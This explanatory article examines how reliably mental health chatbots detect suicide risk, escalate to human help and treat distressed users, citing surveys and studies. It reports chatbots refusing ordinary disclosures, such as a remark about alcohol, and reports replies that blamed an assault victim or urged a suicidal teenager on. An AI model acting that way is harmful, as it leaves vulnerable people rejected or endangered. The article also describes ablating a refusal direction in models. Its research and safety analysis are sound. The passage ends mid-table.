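# Reliability requirements for mental health chatbots: missed suicide risk, harmful treatment, escalation and testing

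## What are mental health chatbots, and what could "reliable" mean for them?

A mental health chatbot is a program that people talk to, by typing or by voice, about distress, symptoms or personal trouble. The first was ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum programmed in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. For decades its successors followed scripts, choosing among replies that developers had written in advance. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, instead composes a new reply each time from patterns in its training text. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, traces a new safety problem to this change. Developers could keep a scripted chatbot mostly harmless by writing its replies carefully, but they can't read a language model's replies before users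 do. Deaths and lawsuits have since made the reliability of these systems a public issue.

A reader in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. The Find A Helpline directory lists services in other countries. If the danger is immediate, the reader can call an emergency number such as 911 or 112.

### Three kinds of chatbot

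Most people who discuss their troubles with a chatbot probably use one that wasn't designed for mental health support. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can write code and plan holidays, but they will also discuss a divorce or a panic attack. According to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, while about one in ten or fewer use Character.ai, where people talk to invented characters.

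Character.ai belongs to a second group, companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting relationship. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK have used an AI* lists Replika and Nomi as other examples and describes the usual features as a human-like avatar, a personality the user can adjust, and a long memory. People use these chatbots for company, so distress tends to come up in what feels like a conversation with a friend. Autonomy Institute's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) cites early research in which such apps comforted people with little other support, and other studies that warn of dependency.

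Purpose-built chatbots are those that companies and researchers design for mental health support. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) includes two commercial examples, Woebot and Wysa. Their replies are modelled on established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the link between thoughts, feelings and actions. Some purpose-built products are more like ChatGPT than their marketing might suggest. Limbic Care, for instance, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, surrounded by Limbic's own software, which interprets messages and checks them for signs of danger.

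The label "purpose-built" does not guarantee that a chatbot is safe or that a regulator has reviewed it. The US National Eating Disorders Association took its wellness chatbot Tessa offline after it gave weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders. Most mental health apps on the American market are consumer wellness products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review. By November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, and its *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) records that none was for mental health.

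### How many people use them, and for what

Survey estimates of the share of users range from a few per cent to a large majority, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 10% said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they use them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five said they use them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

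The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults at almost the same time and got a higher figure, 16% overall and 28% among those aged 18 to 29. KFF asked about mental health "information or advice" in the past year, which includes people who only looked up a symptom. Eleven per cent of all adults had used AI to look up symptoms or a condition, 11% to seek advice or coping skills, 9% to talk through personal concerns as if with a companion, and 7% to help decide whether to see a professional. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI in these ways (30% against 14%). Only 42% of the mental health users later followed up with a mental health professional, though this figure is based on 234 people and has a margin of error of eight percentage points.

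RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), which reports a survey funded by the National Institute of Mental Health, found that the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. About as many, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Of those who had used a chatbot this way, 63% had told nobody about it, so no parent or clinician was in a position to notice a bad reply. Most users (92%) called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that chatbots tend to flatter, so satisfaction is weak evidence of quality.

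British figures vary even more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,028 people and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. The question, reported in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covered companionship and social interaction as well as support. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable teenagers. The Autonomy Institute's figure of four in five is the highest, and it counts any young person who has ever tried an AI companion.

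Overall percentages can hide higher use among vulnerable people, such as the teenagers in the English figure. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study of adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third of them used it for help with their mental health, but among those in severe psychological distress, almost half did. So even if a chatbot works well for the average user, many of the people who use it for mental health support may be far from average.

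### The clinical vocabulary

Clinicians distinguish between suicidal ideation, plans and intent. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead, or hopes not to wake up, without thinking about killing themselves, and active when they do think about it. A plan is a worked-out idea of how, when or where. Intent is the degree to which the person means to act. A person can have a detailed plan for years with no wish to use it, or form a strong intent within minutes with hardly any plan.

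Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, often to get relief from an unbearable feeling. It calls for a different conversation from suicidal thoughts, though the same person may also have those. Imminent risk is the danger that someone will act on suicidal thoughts within hours or days and so needs help immediately. A single sentence is rarely enough to tell whether risk is imminent, so clinicians follow up a worrying sign with risk exploration, which means asking about intent, plan, access to means, past attempts and protective factors, such as a child or close friend who gives the person a reason to live.

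These distinctions change what a statistic means. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) put that at 1.2 million people a week. The estimate excludes people who expressed only a passive wish to be dead or only hinted at suicide. OpenAI's second figure, 0.05% of messages, includes hints and ideation of any kind, but it doesn't show how many people sent those messages. Both figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

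### The parts of a deployed system

A mental health chatbot usually consists of several programs and, in some products, a few people, though the user sees only one chatbot. Each program or person can fail separately.

The language model writes the replies. Its developers train it to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, to answer with sympathy and to suggest help, but this training can become less effective in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

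A safety classifier is a separate program that scans the conversation and flags signs of risk. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a small AI model that scans conversations on the company's website and flags possible suicidal ideation, including fictional scenarios about suicide. Classifiers can misjudge the content they scan. OpenAI said most cases in which ChatGPT showed content it should have blocked happened because a classifier underestimated the content's severity.

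When the classifier flags something, many products show a crisis message or banner. Anthropic's banner offers a helpline, a chat with a trained person or resources for the user's country. It may also offer a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through a crisis, according to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*. A banner can appear too late, list a number for the wrong country, or appear so often that people stop reading it.

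Some systems then bring in a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small trained team then reviews the case and decides whether to send a brief notice, which includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, which may be too slow for someone about to harm themselves, though it may be soon enough for someone who is getting worse over several days.

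The last part is the outside service, such as a crisis line, an emergency department or a friend who is sent a text message. The chatbot's maker does not run this service and cannot guarantee that anyone will respond. An escalation is any step toward connecting the user with such human help. It may be a referral, which directs users to a service they can contact themselves; an alert to a third person; or a handover, in which a human takes over the conversation.

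The parts work in sequence, so an excellent classifier achieves little if the banner it triggers shows a phone number that no longer works. Developers of most of the 21 systems that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed focused on the first part. Twelve systems used a language model trained further on selected material, and nine relied on written instructions to the model. A smaller group added separate filters or classifiers. In one of these, a high-risk topic removed ChatGPT from the conversation and triggered a pre-written reply with crisis lines. Human oversight was limited across the systems, and most of the procedures for referring people in crisis were underdeveloped.

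Test results need the same care, since a test may cover only one part of a product. VERA-MH, built by Belli and colleagues, most of them employees of the mental health company Spring Health, uses one language model to play a distressed user (a simulated patient) and another to score the chatbot's replies (an automated grader). It scores only the chatbot's text, not banners or human escalation. A product could therefore score badly even if it gets a person to help, or score well with no banners or human escalation.

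### Three demands inside "flawless"

A flawless mental health chatbot would recognize every conversation that contains risk and give the required response. A conversation that contains risk but doesn't get that response is a missed case. The chatbot would also avoid false alarms, which are crisis responses to someone who is merely tired or sad, because a false alarm teaches that person to say less next time. And it would treat people well throughout, whether or not they are at risk.

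Suppose a man writes that he has lost his job, that his family would be better off without him, and that he has been writing letters for them to find. One chatbot replies that it cannot discuss this, gives him the number of a crisis line and ends the conversation. It has detected the danger but cut off a man who may have told nobody else. Another chatbot tells him that losing a job is a real grief and that his love for his family is plain, then asks what he enjoyed about the work. This reply is kind but misses the sign of suicide risk in the letters. A better chatbot would ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself, continue the conversation as he answers, and help him reach a person. If he had written only that the job hunt was killing him, the first chatbot's reply would have been a false alarm.

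Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues retell a real case of a kind reply that missed the point. A user pretending to be a child told a mental health chatbot about being raped. The chatbot said it was sorry, and added that the message showed how much the user cared about connection, which was "really kind of beautiful".

Tests rarely measure all three demands. VERA-MH gives separate scores for detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care and keeping a supportive tone, so its scores can distinguish the man's two bad replies. But when a simulated conversation contains no risk, the grader marks it as not relevant and stops, so false alarms go unscored. Good treatment is the hardest of the three to define because experts disagree about it. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

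### Measures of accuracy, and what an average hides

The first two demands have standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of risk-bearing conversations that a detector catches. If 100 conversations contain risk and it flags 90, its sensitivity is 90% and it misses ten. Specificity is the share of risk-free conversations that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that actually contain risk. Engineers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", and OpenAI uses those words when it explains that useful recall means tolerating some false positives.

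The trade-off comes from the threshold, the level of estimated risk at which a classifier raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more people at risk but also raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. The developers of Clare R, one of the chatbots in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, deliberately made their filter flag too much because a human checked what it flagged. Because conversations with risk are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it has high sensitivity and specificity.

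Because messages showing suicidal thinking are rare, overall accuracy is also a nearly worthless measure. If, as OpenAI estimates, 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, a classifier that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% of messages correctly and miss every person at risk.

A milder version of this problem affects any average. OpenAI reported that a 2025 version of its GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The company deliberately chose hard cases, so the remaining 9% doesn't measure how often the model fails in everyday use. It also doesn't show whether the failures were scattered at random or mostly affected one group, such as teenagers or people who write indirectly. Language models also generate text partly at random, so the same message can get a good reply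 one time and a poor one the next.

A chatbot's measured reliability also depends on whether evaluators count replies or conversations. Suppose a chatbot gives 39 sound replies in a long conversation and then a dangerous one, much like the breakdown that OpenAI described. It was right in 97.5% of its replies, but the whole conversation counts as a failure because the person in it received a dangerous reply.

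## How can a chatbot's treatment of a distressed person do harm?

A chatbot's reply can hurt someone even if it contains nothing dangerous. For example, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is a minor inconvenience to someone who wants a recipe, but a person who has just typed for the first time that they wish they were dead may take it as a judgment of them.

### Why the same words hurt some people more

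Two ideas from clinical psychology help explain the difference. Invalidation means treating a person's feelings as wrong, exaggerated or unimportant. It is often unintentional, as when a friend tells a grieving person to look on the bright side. Rejection sensitivity is a tendency to expect rejection, to see it in ambiguous behaviour and to react to it strongly. A person with this tendency may notice a slight cooling of tone that others would miss. Hopelessness can also lead a person to see rejection in a reply. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed a clinician who predicted that a hopeless person would take a refusal to mean "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

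A chatbot's poor response can harm a distressed person even after the conversation ends. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) summarises research on what happens when people turn to others at the start of a mental illness. Those conversations affect their later quality of life and social functioning. If the conversations go badly, people may come to expect rejection, stop telling anyone about the illness, and apply the prejudice against mental illness to themselves, which psychologists call self-stigma. People with self-stigma are less likely to stick with treatment.

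People react socially to chatbots too, although all of that research concerns human listeners and a program's opinion might matter less. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, note that users of ELIZA felt that it understood them and even asked for time alone with it. They argue that an unsuitable reply can make a user feel rejected, just as a suitable one can make them feel connected. Knowing that the listener is a machine doesn't always prevent the hurt. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees felt betrayed even though he knew he was dealing with "just the machine with safety protocols".

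### Feeling unheard

Users were complaining about dismissive chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In *For an App Supposed to Make Its Users Feel Better*, Haque and Rubya (2022) analysed 4,923 app-store reviews of 164 mental health apps, written between January 2019 and May 2021, when such chatbots mostly followed scripts. One reviewer wrote, "It cut me off & said goodbye before I was finished," and imagined how hard that would hit someone emotionally unstable. Another told a chatbot about a good day, and it asked about three times why they said so. The researchers were looking for criticism and kept only long reviews, so their collection can't show how common these experiences were.

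Professionals who tried such products noticed similar faults. In 2023, eight people from psychology, psychotherapy, social work and crisis support played their own clients in conversations with Wysa and Replika (Moylan and Doherty, 2025, *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*). When a social worker wrote that she was being abused, Wysa offered her a grounding exercise, a technique for calming down. A crisis volunteer played someone who had been raped as a child, and Wysa blurred out the age he gave. When he told Replika that he felt suicidal, it answered "you are important XOXO". Participants worried that such evasive replies could leave a real client ashamed. The group was small, though, and had under two years' professional experience on average.

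Large language models write more fluently, but they can also reject and blame people. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes two studies from 2025. In the first, the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers in trouble and talked to 25 chatbots. One chatbot responded to an account of sexual assault with "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention." Another told a teenager with suicidal thoughts to go ahead and said it had no interest in their life. Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones on all five measures, including empathy. In the second study, licensed psychologists read simulated counselling sessions with models such as GPT-4 and found replies that made a lonely client feel more rejected.

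### When the safety measure does the hurting

Developers build chatbots to refuse some requests in order to protect people. Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that a sudden refusal can itself harm someone. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". It is secondary because it comes from the protective measure and not from the person's original distress.

1. A person who can't afford, reach or face a human helper confides in a chatbot. Its warm replies build trust, and sometimes something like attachment.
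2. As the person reveals more, a message trips a safety rule. A scripted disclaimer or a hotline number replaces the warm voice, and the conversation stops.
3. The person can't see the rule. Without an explanation for the change, they may feel rejected, ashamed or simply confused.
4. The break comes when they most need steadiness. In psychotherapy, ending treatment without a transition counts as abandonment, partly because it can revive old insecurities in people with a history of rejection, trauma or depression.
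5. The person ends up more distressed and less willing to seek help again, from a chatbot or from a human. A rule that exists to prevent physical harm may then have made it more likely.

Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis in a viewpoint paper. Their main illustration is an anonymous post on the social platform RedNote, whose writer had felt "100% unconditional empathy" until a safety warning interrupted the chat. Ni founded Symbiotic Future AI, a company that works on human-AI interaction in mental health. The first two steps plainly happen. The fourth rests on an analogy with therapy, though they concede that a chatbot shares no goals with its user and has no professional duty to them. The fifth step matters most for safety but has the least evidence.

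Ni and Yang propose the Compassionate Completion Standard, which replaces the cut-off with a gradual ending. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis. When it detects risk, it slows the conversation down, acknowledges the feeling, and says plainly that a safety rule restricts what it can discuss. It then offers two to four choices, such as a calming exercise, a draft message to someone the user trusts, or a plan for calling a helpline. It takes responsibility for the restriction ("These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you"), helps to plan the next step, checks that the user agrees with it, and tells them they can come back. Ni and Yang want randomised trials of this procedure and note that the extra steps might keep people in high-risk conversations for longer.

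Accounts from people who have met refusals only partly support the argument. Tang and colleagues, funded by the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One man said that a refusal made him feel he was "losing a friend", but he later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. Another man mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. After that, he no longer felt that it was on his side.

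The survey ratings of refusals were also close to neutral. Users gave them an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, where 4 is neutral. Both groups expected the long-term effects to be better than the short-term ones. The researchers drew the scenarios mostly from online complaints, so a random sample of refusals might have scored higher.

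One woman said in an interview that she preferred blunt refusals because she could at least recognise them. She called gentle ones "camouflage" and said they polluted the voice that was supposed to support her. The remedy of ending a conversation gradually could have the same fault if the chatbot keeps the tone of a friend while enforcing a rule. The professionals generally favoured sending people to human care, though one said that a bare crisis number can feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

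### Withdrawal without a refusal

A chatbot can also withdraw from a distressed person without refusing anything. Judd and colleagues, from the nonprofit UL Research Institutes and Sentio University, which trains therapists, looked for this behavior in OLMo-2-32b. They chose the model because its maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and code, so other researchers can investigate what causes the behavior they find.

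The team took seven risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour from a large meta-analysis: a past suicide attempt, past suicidal ideation, past non-suicidal self-injury, past psychiatric hospitalisation, a diagnosis of depression, hopelessness, and stressful life events. They invented five clients who would each disclose all seven in random order, one per message. In July 2025, 40 mental health professionals and three trainees volunteered to play these clients, wording each disclosure themselves. After every reply, they recorded whether the model had recognised the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a specific resource, and invited the client to keep talking about the problem. They rated 829 replies.

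Some raters are stricter than others, and some statements draw unusual replies. To allow for this, the researchers used mixed-effects logistic regression, with a separate equation for each of the five features:

log-odds of the feature = baseline + effect of turn number + effect of risk factor + rater effect + statement effect

The last two terms absorb the quirks of individual raters and statements, so that these don't distort the estimate for turn number.

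OLMo-2 almost always showed empathy, but it invited the client to continue in only 14% of its replies, and did so less often as the client disclosed more. When the latest message was about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 5% on the first turn and 0.8% on the seventh (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 3.5%). Over the same turns, the odds that the model acknowledged risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns, so a test that measured only acknowledgment of risk and empathy would have shown an improvement. Clinicians would want the conversation to stay open, since research cited by Judd and colleagues found that asking about suicide doesn't plant the idea and may weaken it.

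OLMo-2 might issue fewer invitations in any long conversation, whatever the client discloses. The study can't rule this out, because the number of disclosures rose with the number of turns and nobody played a client who talked about something harmless for seven turns. Only one person rated each reply, although clinicians who used the same checklist in an earlier study agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The raters judged replies against clinical guidelines, and a real client might have felt differently about those replies.

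### What happens inside a model that refuses

If refusals hurt distressed people, a developer might remove them. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, October 2026) tested the effect of doing so. The researchers, mostly at universities and partly funded by the US National Institutes of Health, gave eight models social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal ideation or self-harm. Most of the models hardly ever refused. The exceptions were two small models, Phi-4-mini, which failed to engage with 21 to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-8B, which failed to engage with 10 to 19%.

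A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction, *d*, along which harmful requests score high. They left out every request about suicide or self-harm, yet the disclosures that scored high along *d* were the ones that Phi-4-mini and Llama tended to refuse. The two models may therefore refuse people in distress through the same mechanism they use to refuse people who want help with a crime.

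To check that the direction causes refusals, the team deleted it. If *h* is an activation and *u* is *d* scaled to length one, the edited activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *d* and leaves the rest alone. On sets of posts that the researchers had picked to include many refusals, the two models' outright refusals dropped from between 19 and 31% to under 1%. Deleting a random direction changed little.

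The replies did not become safer. An automated grader checked each one for 29 faults, including inattention, stigma and false information. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, the share of Phi-4-mini's replies with at least one fault rose from 45% to 71%, and Llama's rose from 48% to 72%. Both models also mentioned the risk of suicide less often. Labelling the suicidal themes in the Reddit posts for the models also made these two models refuse less, and four of the eight models gave more faulty replies.

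Clinicians on the team had also written a protocol for how a model should acknowledge the disclosure, check the person's immediate safety and point to support. It significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers then restored the part of the refusal direction that the protocol had suppressed in Phi-4-mini. Refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, yet only 3.7% of the replies contained a fault, so the protocol does more than switch refusal off. Some of its success may be circular, since the same team wrote the protocol and adapted the grader's rubric. The test also used only single posts. Still, the result is a reason not to fix cold replies by loosening refusals alone. Goel and colleagues want a model to withhold instructions for self-harm but keep talking to the person who asked for them.

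### Stigma in the answers and behind them

A chatbot that keeps talking to a distressed person may still give stigmatising answers. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten clinical guidelines and manuals and found that seven tell therapists not to stigmatise clients. They then gave models short descriptions, taken from a US survey of public attitudes, of fictional people with signs of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, or with only everyday worries. They asked each model, for example, whether it would work closely with the person or let them marry into the family, and whether the person was likely to be violent. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 75% of the time, despite instructions that summarised good therapeutic practice.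 Neither model gave a stigmatising answer about the person with everyday worries.

The question about marrying into the family doesn't apply to a chatbot, so it is hard to know what these answers predict. For a second experiment, which was closer to a conversation, the team wrote ten messages that showed signs of delusions, suicidal ideation, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while no model reached 80%. Commercial therapy chatbots responded appropriately about half the time, though each answered only ten messages. When a user claimed to be dead, Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, wrote of "difficult feelings after passing away". All the models tested are now several generations old.

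*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) partly repeats the test of the stigma questions. It adds four conditions and eight newer models, and has the models write out their reasoning before answering. The online therapy company BetterHelp employs the researchers and paid for the study. The more capable Claude models gave less stigmatising answers, but their reasoning did not show the same improvement. One model answered that it would accept a woman with depression into the family because depression is treatable, which suggests that it might reject someone with an untreatable illness. Models also tended to treat everyday worries as symptoms, especially when the prompt gave them the role of therapist.

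Users often see only the answer, so prejudice in the reasoning harms them only if it affects the answer. The grading is also open to question. Claude Opus 4.5 graded all the reasoning, including its own, and gave itself the fewest marks for stigma on everyday worries, 18 against 40 to 58 for the other models. Some marks also look harsh. The researchers wrote one portrait to represent an eating disorder, then counted it as stigma when a model remarked that the man "shows signs of an eating disorder". Training a chatbot to avoid such marks might make it worse at recognising illness. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that models often mistake negative or toxic language for stigma, which is a further weakness of automated counts.

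### People who say it helped

Many users, however, say chatbots have helped them. Moore and colleagues oppose using chatbots as therapists, but they cite a survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues of language model users with diagnosed mental health conditions. Almost half had used a model for mental health support, and more than half of those had found it helpful. Nine per cent had received replies that were dismissive, incorrect or offensive. Moore and colleagues also cite a survey of more than a thousand Replika users, some of whom credited the chatbot with stopping them from acting on suicidal thoughts.

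Part of a chatbot's appeal is that no human is listening. One man told Tang and colleagues that he was more honest with a chatbot because he didn't have to wonder what someone else would think of him. The woman who preferred blunt refusals has a disability, and she uses ChatGPT to save her energy for the people in her life. Without it, she said, she would be "more alone and more sad". But she also felt ashamed the first time it refused her. A chatbot can evidently help someone for months and still hurt them in a single exchange, and relying on it heavily may make the hurt worse.

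In a four-week trial that Moore and colleagues describe, people who used Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot, improved more than people on a waiting list. But the trial excluded anyone with active suicidal ideation, mania or psychosis, and clinicians reviewed every message that Therabot sent. The result may not carry over to an unsupervised chatbot, or to the people whom a bad reply could hurt most.

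### From hurtful replies to a rate of harm

None of these studies measures how often bad treatment causes harm. The 14% for OLMo-2 and the 38% for GPT-4o measure how often each model produced a certain kind of text. The interviews and surveys record what users felt, or what clinicians expect their clients to feel. The idea that such feelings lead people to give up on help, or bring them closer to suicide, is an inference from research on human relationships. The 9% in Rousmaniere and colleagues' survey is the share of people who received a bad reply, whether or not it harmed them, and it counts insults and factual errors together.

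To calculate a rate of harm, researchers would need to know how many distressed people received a hurtful reply and how many of them got worse because of it. The company that runs a chatbot has the conversation but seldom learns what happened to the person, which a family or therapist may know without ever seeing the conversation. Surveys of current users would also miss anyone who stopped using a chatbot after it hurt them.

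Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A chatbot often refuses because someone is already getting worse, so simply comparing people who were refused with people who weren't would make the refusal look like the cause of the crisis that triggered it. And when a chatbot's replies amplify a vulnerability over many turns, there may be no single message that caused the harm. If clinicians were on hand and followed both groups for some weeks, a randomised trial could compare an ordinary refusal with the gradual ending that Ni and Yang propose, but it would measure only the difference between two ways of refusing. No ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot that blames or mocks them, so evidence about the worst replies will have to come from ordinary use.

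## How can a system recognise that someone is in danger?

Neither clinicians nor computers, including chatbots, can reliably predict who will die by suicide. A chatbot can, however, recognise risk that a person has expressed, which is an easier task.

### Why nobody predicts suicide well

*Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reviews several meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies and found that any single risk factor predicts suicide attempts and deaths only marginally better than chance, and that predictions had not improved in 50 years of research. Large and colleagues pooled 37 studies that combined at least two pieces of information to identify high-risk psychiatric patients. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, against 0.9% of the others. Still, about 95% of the high-risk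 patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the patients who did were outside the high-risk group. Clinicians' judgement was no better in a meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues. Of the patients who harmed themselves after leaving hospital, clinicians had judged 70% to be not at risk.

Machine learning hasn't solved the problem of predicting suicide and self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Depending on the outcome and the study design, the algorithms had a sensitivity of 45 to 82% and a specificity of 91 to 95%, but only 6 to 17% of their alarms were right (the positive predictive value). That share depends heavily on the population. The researchers calculated that, for a hypothetical algorithm of roughly this accuracy, 0.1% of alarms about suicide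 would be right in the general population, while 66% of alarms about repeated self-harm would be right among people whom a hospital had already treated for self-harm. Most of the algorithms worked from health records. A language model that reads a person's own words has information those records lack and might do better, but it would still be trying to predict a rare event.

To recognise imminent risk, a chatbot would also have to predict over a very short period. This is harder, because an alarm about next week would be wrong for someone who dies in three months. Teismann and colleagues use the accuracy found by Large and colleagues to calculate false positives for patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, a group at unusually high risk. For each correct prediction, they calculate about 77 false positives over a year and about 4,600 over a single day. The one-day figure is a rough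 estimate, because it uses the suicide rate for the first week. Suicidal thoughts can also intensify quickly, and 11 to 17% of people who have attempted suicide say they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand.

About half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them when a clinician or researcher asks, according to the psychologist Joseph Obegi's review of 22 studies, reported in Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). About half of those who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in the preceding week or month. Obegi says people fear being shamed, accused of seeking attention, or sent to hospital.

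Even knowing exactly who has voiced suicidal thoughts would be a poor way to predict who will die by suicide. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies to measure how well expressed suicidal ideation predicts later suicide. Sensitivity was 41%, meaning that about 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal ideation when assessed earlier. Outside psychiatric settings, where most chatbot users are, sensitivity was only 22%. Of the people who had expressed ideation, 1.7% died by suicide over an average of nine years. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* covers 1,000 referrals to general psychiatry. Almost half of the patients reported suicidal ideation, but suicide during the episode of care was very rare.

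### Recognising what someone has expressed

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has thought about killing herself every night this week. A detector that flags her message is correct even if she is alive and well a year later, because the flag concerns what she said. A clinician can check it by reading the same words. Nobody can check a prediction about her future until the period it covers has passed, and if she gets help in the meantime, nobody will know whether the prediction was right.

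Teismann and colleagues want clinicians to make much the same change. In their severity-based approach, a clinician describes the person's current suicidal thoughts rather than forecasting what will happen. The description covers how frequent and intense the thoughts are, whether the person can control them, whether there is intent or a plan, and how close the person is to acting. They justify acting by a precautionary principle taken from Obegi, which holds that when a threat to life is plausible and serious, doing nothing is unacceptable even if nobody can quantify the threat. Doctors already treat chest pain this way. England's guideline on self-harm likewise tells clinicians not to sort people into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment.

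A developer whose detector catches 95% of the conversations in which people express risk cannot claim that it will catch 95% of the users who go on to attempt suicide, because many of those users never tell the chatbot they are at risk.

### Why most alarms can be false

Recognising expressed risk is easier than prediction, but such risk is still rare. Suppose that 1,500 of 1,000,000 conversations with a general-purpose chatbot contain risk. That is 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT users, although OpenAI counted people, not conversations. Suppose also that the detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%.

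- Of the 1,500 conversations with risk, it catches 0.95 × 1,500 = 1,425 and misses 75.
- Of the 998,500 conversations without risk, it wrongly flags 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985.
- Its positive predictive value is 1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985), or about 12.5%.

There are seven false alarms for every correct one because the group without risk is so large that even 1% of it is many people.

The same detector's alarms would be right much more often on a purpose-built chatbot, where more people arrive in distress. In *Chatbot Safety*, the psychiatrist Thomas Insel reports that a language model flagged risk in about 4% of 20,000 conversations with one such chatbot, Ash. If 4% of conversations do contain risk, the detector would raise 38,000 correct alarms and 9,600 false ones in a million conversations, so about 80% of its alarms would be right. A company therefore can't apply a positive predictive value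 measured on one product to another.

### Setting the threshold

This table shows the effect of moving the threshold. The middle row repeats the general-purpose chatbot example. The other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same detector with a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
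| Strict | 80% | 99.9% | 1,200 | 300 | about 1,000 | 55% |
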